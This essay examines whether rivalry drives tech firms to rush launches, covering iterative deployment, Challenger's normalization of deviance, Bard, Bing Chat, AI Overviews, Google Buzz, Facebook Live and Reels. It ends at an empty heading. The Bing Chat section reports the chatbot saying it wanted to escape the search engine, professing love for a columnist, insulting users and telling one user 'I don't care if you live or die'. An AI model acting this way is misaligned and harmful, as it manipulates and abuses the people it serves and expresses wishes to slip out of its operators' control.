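Iterative deployment relies on fixing faults quickly after release. OpenAI has defended it since 2023 by arguing that no laboratory test can reveal every way people will use and misuse a model. Gradual releases also give the public and governments time to adjust to each model before a more powerful one appears. A developer that worked in secret for years and then released a far more capable system would spare people the faults of early versions but leave them less prepared.

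Chatbots suit this approach fairly well. The developer usually runs the model on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, change the model for every user at once or switch it off. It can also start with a small group of users. But it has no such control over copies that people download, as they can with Meta's Llama models.

As with other software, a repair can come too late. For example, a developer can't take back instructions for making a weapon once someone has them. Learning from a release also takes time. If a rival's launch makes a company release its next model before it has studied the faults of the last one, the company loses much of the benefit of deploying in steps.

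### Would a disaster slow the industry?

Fear of a public backlash might restrain developers even where customers and courts don't. In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist John Thornhill warns that without stronger safeguards, any disaster could provoke public fury and an overreaction by regulators. Nuclear power is the usual precedent. According to Just Security, public backlash after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the industry. Tangermann, citing The Economist, reports that AI executives also fear a Chernobyl-style event that would turn people against their technology.

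A developer that believed Thornhill's argument would have a selfish reason to take care. But the backlash would also hurt careful firms, so the firm responsible would bear only part of the loss. If a ban would make each of five developers lose 100, a developer deciding whether to rush would have a selfish reason to consider its own loss, but not the 400 the others would lose. The argument therefore gives AI companies a good reason to want rules that bind all of them, but a weaker reason to slow down alone.

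The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge thinks it "very plausible" that AI will have a disaster like the fire that destroyed the airship Hindenburg in 1937. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), he nevertheless calls the commercial pressure behind under-tested AI "unbearable", so fear of a backlash had evidently not removed that pressure.

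People who blame rivalry also object that this kind of correction happens only after a disaster. The Irish Times argues that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain, and names competition between companies and between countries as the two biggest obstacles to doing so. Barkett and colleagues add that investigators could reconstruct earlier industrial disasters and propose reforms, whereas a large enough AI failure might be impossible to understand or recover from. This objection is strongest for harm that spreads quickly or is permanent.

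### How NASA came to accept a known fault

Other critics think the company's managers are responsible. The Week quotes US Vice President JD Vance as telling AI companies in September 2026, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products* reports similar advice from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia: "If the product is not safe, just don't release it."

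The market and legal views both assume that managers know when a product is unsafe. In a 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how competent people can fail to know this. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

Barkett and colleagues recount that on flights before the Challenger disaster, engineers had seen and recorded erosion of the O-rings, the seals that closed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly depart from a safety norm without a disaster until they regard the departure as normal.

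On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because they feared that the boosters' seals could fail in the below-freezing temperatures forecast. Managers overruled them. The launch had already slipped several times, and NASA's managers now expected anyone who wanted to wait to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, rather than requiring proof that it was safe.

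The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the accident were weaker evidence of its safety than they seemed. A spacecraft with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight would have a 38% chance of completing 24 flights safely.

Vaughan argues that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe, whereas the familiar explanation is that managers weigh lives against a schedule and choose the schedule. If organisations fail because managers misjudge the danger, heavier penalties may not help much. In the two-firm example, a penalty of 1,000 would deter a manager who correctly put the danger at 10%. But a manager who had come to think the danger was 1% would expect to lose only 10, and would launch.

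### From O-rings to AI models

Barkett and colleagues see the same drift at Three Mile Island and in the 737 MAX, and argue that AI developers now work under the conditions that produce it. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. A model that passes its tests and causes no visible disaster makes the next one easier to approve. Safety researchers and the people who decide on launches often work in separate parts of the company, so warnings may not reach anyone who can act on them. Developers also judge their models by safety frameworks they wrote themselves.

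Iterative deployment can make this drift worse, because people can mistake each uneventful release for proof that the method is safe. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring developers to have new evidence of safety before each release, and giving the power to halt a release to people who don't report to the managers trying to ship it. They don't reject iterative deployment itself.

The comparison between AI companies and organizations such as NASA and Boeing has weaknesses. It relies on disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, so the cases show how normalization of deviance works but not how often it ends badly. An engineer can inspect an eroded seal, whereas AI researchers often can't tell a worrying anomaly from a system's normal behaviour. AI companies also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Resignations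 by safety researchers and repeated changes to safety frameworks are consistent with normalization of deviance, but also with companies learning as they go.

### How a review team loses its power

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to describe how a company can keep its safety reviewers but stop acting on their findings.

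Managers may cut the time for a review. If engineers, lawyers and outside specialists need a month to examine a model together and get four days, they can fill in the forms but can't investigate much. The reviewers may also lack the power to stop a release, in which case they can only advise the managers who want to launch. When the engineering, legal, policy and product departments each check part of a model, each may assume that another has dealt with a danger, and nobody has clear authority to stop the release.

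All of this can happen without anyone opposing safety, and Frimpong found no company that openly rejected it. Leaders can sincerely support a review team that still loses every argument about a launch date. Frimpong calls the process "ethics suppression" to distinguish it from ethics washing, in which a company adopts principles mainly for show.

The study can't establish that competition caused the loss of authority. Frimpong worked alone, without interviews or internal records, and picked companies with both intense competition and known controversies. The study included no companies under light competitive pressure for comparison.

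Timing is also a problem, because part of the evidence about Google concerns the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 intensified the race in chatbots. Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft, which could mean that Microsoft managed its reviews better or kept its disputes private.

Frimpong reports the same general pattern at all four companies, despite their different structures. If that is right, it supports the view that rivalry is to blame, because good management would probably have protected at least one of the review teams.

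### A resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson blames the culture of one company, OpenAI. Robinson worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. After resigning, Robinson published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in the Atlantic in 2026.

According to The Indian Express, Robinson writes in an essay that OpenAI relies heavily on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, and that it "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Robinson argues that "the time for trial and error is over" and that advanced AI needs safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

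An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That could be true even if the company holds back only its most dangerous models and hurries the rest.

Robinson worked on 12 launches, so this account is more valuable than an outsider's opinion, and other OpenAI staff have given similar warnings. But it is a complaint about culture and doesn't identify a planned check that OpenAI dropped. It also doesn't show whether the culture came from managers' own choice to move fast or from their efforts to keep up with competitors who were moving fast too.

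### Whether pressure shapes the managers

People who blame rivalry think competition helps determine who runs a company and how cautious they can be. Investors may prefer a chief executive who releases products quickly, and a company that waits may lose the income it needs to pay for more testing. Vance's advice to stop is sound if a manager knows the product is dangerous, but a manager who is unsure would have to accept a definite delay to avoid a harm that might never happen.

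Differences between firms don't refute this argument. Suppose two companies tested new products for 12 and 8 months, then cut testing to 6 and 4 months after a new rival appeared. The first company tests 50% longer than the second in both periods because of how it is managed, but both halved their testing because of the rival. Anyone who compared the companies only after the rival arrived would see the effect of management and miss the effect of rivalry.

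Barkett and colleagues propose tracking AI developers over time by comparing the published revisions of their safety frameworks. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety. If it is drifting, its revisions should make the rules more permissive and follow competitive events such as a rival's launch.

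## Search: Bing Chat, Bard and AI Overviews

Google had its own chatbots before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept them from the public. Four months after that launch, it released a chatbot, Bard, against the advice of its own risk reviewers. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in the same period. The evidence that a rival caused the rush is much stronger for Google than for Microsoft, though people often treat the two launches as one story.

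### Google before ChatGPT

Google's researchers developed much of the technology behind today's chatbots, but when ChatGPT appeared, the company had not built a consumer version of that technology into any of its products. Employees attributed this to caution about the technology's power and the ethics of adding it to search, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation in Insurance Journal. Even Google's engineers could find it hard to access the company's most advanced models. Hummel recounts in *The Dangers Of Google's A.I. Caution* that two of Google's leading AI researchers had warned that chatbots were the future, but executives did not take their advice.

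Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, points out that Google had more to lose than anyone else if people started asking chatbots instead of searching. Whatever the mix of motives, Google's conduct before November 2022 is a baseline for judging what it did later.

Chatbots had already embarrassed other companies. According to Semafor, Microsoft released a bot on Twitter in 2016 that was soon posting racist slurs, and took it offline in less than 24 hours. Meta later withdrew a bot trained on scientific papers after it produced a fake study about the benefits of eating crushed glass.

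### ChatGPT and the "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Helen Toner, a board member at the time of the release, as saying that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Shivon Zilis, another former board member, testified in 2026 in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said the board had been extremely concerned that nobody told it about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Without knowing about the launch, the board couldn't ask whether ChatGPT was ready, but neither account shows that OpenAI cut any tests.

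In December Google's leaders declared a "code red", an internal emergency over the new competition. The following month The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing The New York Times, reported that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms. In a company presentation, Google also said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take and find ways for AI teams to review their own work. Meta employees shared memos urging the company to approve AI products faster.

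The changes at Google also affected the standards for individual products. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance there, met in December with the group that upheld the company's AI principles and suggested that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scores products' readiness in several categories. Child safety still required 100%, but Gennai said that for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, 80% or 85% might be enough, rather than 99%. Outsiders don't know what a percentage point measures, so they can't tell how much more bias this would allow.

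Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of new products as long as the company called them "experiments". Google adopted this approach about three months before its reviewers gave their verdict on Bard, so it was not a response to their findings.

### Three days in February 2023

Google announced Bard on Monday, February 6, 2023, and Microsoft unveiled the new Bing the next day. On Wednesday, Google held an event in Paris, where an executive could not demonstrate a new feature because the phone it ran on had gone missing. Fast Company Middle East also found a worse mistake in Google's Monday press materials. In a promotional image, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a different telescope had taken years earlier.

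MIT Technology Review (2023) reported that Bing Chat also gave people wrong or nonsensical answers, including conspiracy theories, almost as soon as they could try it. But investors punished Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value a day after the Bard mistake, according to *Chatbots Got Big—and Their Ethical Red Flags Got Bigger* (2023).

This loss is ambiguous evidence that markets correct haste. Some investors may have sold because Bard was unreliable, and others because Google seemed to be falling behind Microsoft, which is a reason to launch products sooner. The AI researcher Alex Hanna guessed at the time that the episode would not become a cautionary tale.

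At a staff meeting on March 2, an employee called the launch "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagreed and said the company had been working on AI for a long time. Asked about the failed demonstration, Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, said that Bard had not launched and was still in testing. Bard opened to the public later that month.

### The warnings about Bard

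Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers and reviewed internal documents. In February, one employee wrote to an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts. Shortly before launching Bard, Google asked staff to test it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving would probably get someone killed or seriously injured.

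In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that no one person made the decision, and described adding risks to the reviewers' list and passing the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. The two accounts differ on who made the decision, but in both, Google launched a product that its reviewers had called unready.

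Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. Some staff thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others had long wanted to release new technology to the public as soon as possible, because feedback would improve it faster. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots, saw "some positive changes" coming from the code red and from "OpenAI pushing Google's buttons".

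Workers who are unhappy with a launch are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the 18 who did may not be typical. The internal messages from before the launch are stronger evidence.

Google clearly made its decision after a rival's launch, and it clearly loosened its review before overruling it. It is less clear that this caused Bard's faults. The telescope error appeared in February, a month before the overruled evaluation, and anyone who had looked up the claim could have caught it. Every chatbot on the market also gave wrong answers. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) suggests that it may be unfair to criticise Google alone, since OpenAI's and Microsoft's chatbots also produced confident falsehoods, and that companies need a period of public testing. A few more months of work would not have made Bard reliable, but might have given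 Google time to block advice on dangerous subjects such as flying and diving. The added guardrails may have blocked some of it.

Without ChatGPT, Google would probably still have released a chatbot eventually, but later and under stricter rules. The evidence for this is unusually good. Google already had the technology and had consistently withheld it, then changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Critics and supporters of the change inside Google agreed that OpenAI was the reason for it. Pichai's point that Google had worked on AI for years explains how the company could launch so quickly, but not why it chose to do so in March 2023.

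### Bing Chat and the complaints from India

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published a long conversation with Bing Chat. The chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved Roose and that his marriage was unhappy. It also insulted other users. Such replies tended to come in long conversations, so Microsoft limited conversations to five turns (a turn is one message and its reply), as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported. Microsoft slowly lifted the restriction as it refined the model, according to Jacob Roach of Digital Trends.

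Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, defended testing the chatbot in the open. His was the usual argument for iterative deployment, that real users find faults that laboratory testing can't. But users had already encountered the chatbot's hostile replies during Microsoft's trial in India, where it told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed". One user posted a complaint on a Microsoft forum on November 23, 2022, and another wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered seemed not to know what they were talking about.

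Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, at first said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that the team had missed some cases. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, engineers and policy experts had thoroughly assessed the technology before its release. Both men may have been sincere. The company seems to have run a public trial and failed to read some of the results.

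Microsoft introduced the five-turn limit within days of the bad publicity, so it could probably have had it in place at launch if someone had acted on the complaints from India. But more time would not have removed the fault altogether. A year later, a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked the chatbot, by then called Copilot, not to use emojis because they caused extreme pain. It kept using them, and Fortune (2024) quotes it as adding, "I don't care if you live or die."

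### Whether anyone approved the trial

In the India trial, Microsoft may also have let people use GPT-4 before its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI had approved the model. Microsoft says that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 to examine powerful models before their first release, and that it used them for several models, including GPT-4.

For a time the two sides disagreed about which model the trial in India had used. The trial would have needed the board's approval for GPT-4 only if it used that model. Microsoft's 2023 statement about India mentioned only "earlier models". The company at first denied using GPT-4 there, then later confirmed it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a 2026 New Yorker investigation, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, which found that OpenAI had advised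 against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the trial by accident. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, says that an employee told an independent director about it after a board meeting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attended without mentioning it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Journal's Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

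Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). This account of Microsoft's conduct comes from a former employee of its partner, but it agrees with the earlier reporting.

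At the trial, Musk's lawyer also asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organisations, about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without a safety review. "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem," Schizer said, Business Insider reported. But The Mendocino Voice (2026) explains that Schizer's role was to say what the alleged facts would mean if true, so his answer is not evidence of what happened in India.

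Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly claimed the company's lawyers had cleared a different model to skip the safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). That model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released a year after the complaints from India. Her testimony suggests that the board's authority was weak in general.

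The jury rejected Musk's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle who approved the trial in India.

### Whether Microsoft was answering a rival

The evidence that Microsoft skipped a planned check in India is fairly strong, but rivalry explains Microsoft's conduct less well than Google's. The user's complaint of November 23 came a week before ChatGPT launched, so ChatGPT can't have caused the trial. Microsoft says it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020. Bard can't have prompted the launch of Bing Chat either, since Google announced Bard only the day before.

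Microsoft was the challenger, with a small search engine, an investment in OpenAI and a chance to take customers from a much larger company that had hesitated. It meant to start the race that Nadella announced. Schillace sent his email about the danger of delay the month after the launch, so it shows the mood at Microsoft but does not explain the decision to launch.

The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI urged caution because reducing the inaccurate and strange replies might take time. Microsoft went ahead, and for five weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4, users of the new Bing were trying an early version of it, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023) reported. It is not known whether the safety board had approved GPT-4 by the public launch, and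 the missing approval in India does not prove that it had not.

Without a rival to overtake, Microsoft would have had less to gain from moving early. It might have expected Google to release a chatbot soon and wanted to launch first, but no document from before the launch shows this. The best sign of a change at Microsoft is that it kept Bing Chat running with shorter conversations after the chatbot gave objectionable replies in 2023, whereas it had withdrawn an earlier chatbot within a day in 2016. The comparison is imperfect because the 2016 bot posted slurs in public, while Bing Chat replied to one person at a time.

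Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, describes the contest between Google and Microsoft as "a race to the bottom". Google's conduct fits that description, because it lowered its standards after a competitor's launch. Microsoft's conduct would fit only if it had taken less care because of something Google did, and the evidence doesn't show that.

### AI Overviews

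In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone who searched in the United States. These are summaries written by a model and placed above the ordinary results. Some recommended putting glue on pizza to hold the cheese in place, or eating a small rock every day. The glue advice came from an old joke on the forum Reddit, and the rock advice came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, replied in a blog post that the company had tested the feature extensively and that hardly anyone had asked about eating rocks before screenshots of the answer spread. She said Google was now limiting the feature's use of satire and forum posts.

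Ordinary error explains these answers at least as well as competitive pressure does. Google had competitors by then, but it had also let volunteers use an earlier version for a year, and no evidence has emerged that it overruled an internal evaluation, as happened with Bard. The errors arose because the model could not recognise jokes. Longer testing might have exposed this problem, although testers tend to ask fewer silly questions than the public does.

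Rivalry may still explain why Google put generated answers in search at all. At the staff meeting in March 2023, an employee asked why search should be the first big use for models that are "not good at ensuring their text is fact-based". Krawczyk answered that "Bard is not search." Fourteen months later Google was using the same kind of model to answer searches, and it probably would not have done so that soon without ChatGPT.

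### Bing's share of search and the harm done

Microsoft gained little ground in search. StatCounter, a web analytics firm, estimated that Bing had about 3% of searches worldwide before the launch and still had less than 4% at the end of 2023. It did better in some places, including India, where the first complaints came from. Udayavani's *India among top three markets for ChatGPT integrated AI-powered Bing preview* (2023) reports that India was one of the top three markets for the new Bing by April 2023.

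Google's managers could not know this in advance. Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices, which would have been a serious loss. Like the biologists who overestimated their chance of losing a race, Google may have feared Bing more than necessary. ChatGPT was the greater threat, because people could ask it questions instead of using a search engine.

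The documented harm is small compared with that of the Pinto or the 737 MAX. Alphabet's shareholders lost money on paper, and some users had upsetting conversations. Bloomberg's report does not identify anyone who was hurt by following Bard's advice on flying or diving. That is only weak evidence that the launches were harmless, because someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine after reading a chatbot's answer may never connect the mistake to the chatbot, and Google and Microsoft might not hear about it.

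## Social media: Google Buzz, Facebook Live and Instagram Reels

Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, thirteen years before Bard. Like Bard, it was meant to catch up with competitors, in this case Facebook and Twitter, and Google had to change how it worked within four days. Facebook Live and Instagram Reels were also late responses to other companies' successful products, and critics accused Meta, which owns both, of neglecting safety each time.

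Rivalry between social media companies can also do harm without a hurried launch, by encouraging them to make their products addictive. Most of the money that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay in 2026 was for claims about addictive products.

### How Buzz published people's contacts

Network effects protect established social networks from newcomers. *Google's poor social score* (Hempel, 2010), published the day Buzz appeared, pointed out that Google was weak in this market. But Google had Gmail, and people's email showed who knew whom.

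Google added Buzz to Gmail on February 9, 2010. According to *In re Google Buzz*, a case file from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, Buzz gave each user a list of people to follow and a list of followers, and filled both with the people the user emailed or chatted with most. Other Gmail users could see the lists. If a user had a Google profile, search engines could also index that user's lists.

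If a psychologist emailed four patients more than anyone else, for example, Buzz could publish those four names. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reported that thousands of people complained to Google. The contacts Buzz exposed included former spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors.

Gmail offered users two buttons, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". According to the FTC, Google enrolled some of the people who clicked "Nah" in parts of Buzz anyway, and the "Turn Off Buzz" option did not remove them completely. The FTC also said Google did not adequately tell those who clicked "Sweet!" that their most frequent contacts would be public by default.

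Political activists may have been most at risk. Evgeny Morozov, who studies how authoritarian governments use the internet, said that if he worked for the Iranian or Chinese government, he would immediately search activists' Buzz accounts for unknown connections, according to CircleID. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, stressed that nobody had been hurt. He could hardly have known this so soon, since a government that found a dissident's friends through Buzz would not have told Google.

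### The testers Google left out

Todd Jackson, the product manager for Buzz, admitted to the BBC that Google had tested it only internally. Google did not give Buzz to its "Trusted Testers", a network of employees' friends and relatives who try products before they launch. ITPro's *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt* reports that Google admitted it should have tested the service more.

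Google tested Buzz on more than 20,000 employees, according to eWeek's *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says*. But they all worked for the same company, and many presumably emailed colleagues most, so a public list of their contacts would have revealed little. A test that included employees' friends and relatives would have reached people who wrote to a doctor, a lawyer or a former partner, and they would probably have noticed the problem, given how quickly the public did.

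Google made some repairs to Buzz almost at once, and on February 13 it stopped choosing whom people followed and began suggesting names for them to approve. Three days later, EPIC complained to the FTC that strangers could still follow a user automatically until the user blocked them. Bradley Horowitz, a Google executive, told eWeek that the response showed the company's ability to "rapidly iterate and improve the product".

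This is a fair description of iterative deployment, but it does not excuse the launch. If the main fix took four days, Google could have made it before the launch with little delay. The fix also could not make people forget the names they had already seen.

Facebook and Twitter clearly came before Buzz, and Google clearly skipped a check that it had a programme for. That check would probably have caught the kind of fault that resulted. It is harder to show that rivals made Google skip it. CircleID, citing the BBC, reports that Google did so because it wanted to launch quickly, but competition is only one possible reason for wanting that. No internal messages like those about Bard have emerged. Without Facebook and Twitter, Google would have had little reason to turn an email service into a social network, but it might have been just as careless with some other addition to Gmail.

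### An order against deception

In its privacy policy, Google had promised to ask for consent before using personal information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. The FTC charged that Google broke this promise by using Gmail contacts to build a social network, and that it misled people about what the buttons did. The FTC did not accuse Google of launching Buzz too quickly.

Google settled with the FTC in March 2011 without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's order barred Google from misrepresenting how it protects privacy and required it to get users' consent before sharing their information in ways that contradicted its earlier promises. Google also had to run a comprehensive privacy programme, the first that an FTC settlement had required. Independent auditors would check its practices every two years for 20 years, and each violation of the order could cost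 up to $16,000. Gmail users also brought a class action, which Google settled separately.

Google could have faced the same charges even after testing Buzz for a year if it had kept the same defaults. The FTC would have had no such case over a rushed, faulty product that broke no promise. The order was still in force when Google released Bard in 2023, but its terms concern privacy and would not have stopped a chatbot from giving dangerous advice about diving.

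### Two months to build Facebook Live

Two apps, Meerkat and Twitter's Periscope, made live streaming from phones popular in 2015. Facebook entered late, according to a July 2016 article that TechYes reposted. The company already had a live-streaming tool when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided early in 2016 to make live video a top priority and offer it to more than a billion people.

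A year later, the Wall Street Journal reconstructed the decision behind Facebook Live, and the Benton Institute's *Facebook, Rushing Into Live Video, Wasn’t Ready for Its Dark Side* summarises its account. Zuckerberg made a snap decision near the end of a product meeting. The company took more than 100 employees off other projects and put them into what it calls "lockdown", working around the clock. They finished in two months, and Facebook Live launched worldwide in April 2016.

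People soon used Facebook Live to broadcast violence. By March 2017 the Journal had counted at least 50 violent acts on the service, including murders, suicides and the beating of a mentally disabled teenager in Chicago. A month later the count had passed 60, according to BloombergQuint's *Facebook Failed to Hit Pause on Opening Portal to Wicked* (2017). In one case in France, a video of an alleged terrorist holding a child hostage stayed online for 11 hours, according to Horn Diplomat's *New Challenge for Social Media*.

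Nobody has compared these counts with the amount of violence that would have occurred without Facebook Live. Facebook had about 1.8 billion users, and some of the violence would have happened anyway, either unfilmed or streamed on Periscope. Live video also had benefits. In July 2016, Diamond Reynolds streamed the aftermath of the police shooting of her fiancé, Philando Castile, in Minnesota. The video disappeared for a time because of what Facebook called a "technical glitch", and Facebook then restored it with a warning. A stricter system might have kept the public from seeing it at all.

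### Whether more time would have made live video safer

An unnamed source told the Journal that Facebook "didn't grasp the gravity of the medium" while planning Facebook Live, according to CBS News' *Violence on Facebook Live presents censorship dilemma*. Zuckerberg came close to agreeing in a 2017 open letter, which carries more weight than the anonymous remark. He wrote that the issues of the past year had "outstripped our existing processes for governing the community".

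Neither of them described a check that Facebook had planned and then dropped. Two months is very short for a feature on this scale, but Facebook was known for building things fast and fixing problems later. If it would have prepared any other feature the same way, its usual practice was at fault, and pressure from a rival may have made no difference. The lockdown suggests that Live was unusually urgent, but it does not show whether moderators would normally have had longer to prepare.

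Facebook added protections afterwards. In March 2017 it introduced tools for viewers to report that someone streaming might be suicidal, according to EBSCO. After a man in Cleveland killed a stranger in April and posted a video of it, Facebook said it would add 3,000 content reviewers to the 4,500 it had. The Benton Institute notes that this would speed up the removal of violent videos but not stop people from posting them. The killer uploaded the Cleveland video after the murder, according to Nieman Lab's *After New Zealand, is it time for Facebook Live to be shut*, so it is a poor example of the dangers of live streaming, although people often cite it as one.

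The March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, is better evidence of what preparation could achieve, because Facebook had by then had three years to improve. A gunman still streamed the shooting, which killed 51 people, and Facebook's automatic systems failed to detect the video, according to Good Morning America. Facebook then tightened its rules on live streaming.

If Facebook had waited longer to launch Facebook Live in 2016, it could have had more reviewers, suicide-prevention tools and stricter rules from the first day, and some videos would have come down sooner. It would still have had no way to recognise a murder as it happened, because it lacked one even in 2019. Some of the harm came from letting anyone broadcast live to the world, and a later launch would not have prevented that harm.

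Accounts differ on which rival motivated Facebook. The TechYes article names Meerkat and Periscope, while Cynopsis, summarising the Journal, reports that Facebook was losing younger users to Snapchat. Horn Diplomat's article says Facebook expected live video to make people visit more often, stay longer and see more advertisements, so it might well have built the feature even without a rival. Competition more plausibly explains the two-month deadline, but no published document from the meeting confirms this.

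### Why Meta feared TikTok

The motive for Instagram Reels is much better documented because of an antitrust lawsuit. In 2020 the FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, alleging that it had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in 2025, finding that it competes with TikTok and YouTube and holds no monopoly. Meta had a strong incentive to emphasise the threat from TikTok, because that was its defence, but the evidence included documents from before the FTC sued.

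TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018. Its main feature was a stream of short videos, mostly by strangers, that an algorithm picked for each user. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in 2019 Meta attributed almost a quarter of Instagram's yearly loss of user time to TikTok. The opinion also cites a document for Meta's board, which reported that people had used Meta's apps 5% less than expected in the first half of 2020, partly because of TikTok, and forecast that TikTok's growth would cost Meta $3 billion in advertising revenue.

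Instagram added Reels, which copied TikTok's format, in August 2020, and Facebook added it in 2021. By then Meta estimated that people who had downloaded TikTok were using Facebook 17% to 26% less because of it.

Meta seems to have been right to see TikTok as a rival. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, compared India, which banned TikTok in 2020, with a weighted average of other countries that had behaved similarly before the ban. Nine months after the ban, time spent on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and by about 25% in the comparison group.

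Meta's staff paid particular attention to young users. An Instagram presentation on how American teenagers send messages warned of "growing competition" from TikTok. In a 2021 email thread, executives estimated that showing teenagers 80% fewer ads would make them use Facebook only 3% more often. One document in evidence described Reels as a way of "gaining back user timespent from young adults".

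Zuckerberg told the court that the response to TikTok was "highly urgent" (Fortune, 2025) and pointed to a group that had rushed to develop Reels (The Irish Times, 2025). He also said that Meta's leaders had been "a little bit slow" to see the threat in 2018 (MLex). These statements are compatible, because a company that notices a competitor late has less time to respond.

Meta spent heavily to make up for this. It had invested more than $500 million in Reels by 2020, according to an internal email cited in Engadget's *What we’ve learned from the FTC v. Meta antitrust trial*, which also reports that Meta hired over 1,000 people for its video work. Spending later reached about $4 billion a year, according to PPC Land.

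Fear of TikTok also led Meta to consider ideas it never carried out. In 2022 Zuckerberg suggested deleting Facebook users' friend lists, perhaps once a year, so that they would start again. Tom Alison, who ran the Facebook app, told him the plan was not "viable". A colleague can still say no to a chief executive under pressure from a strong rival, as people who stress the role of management point out.

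### Bullying comments on Reels

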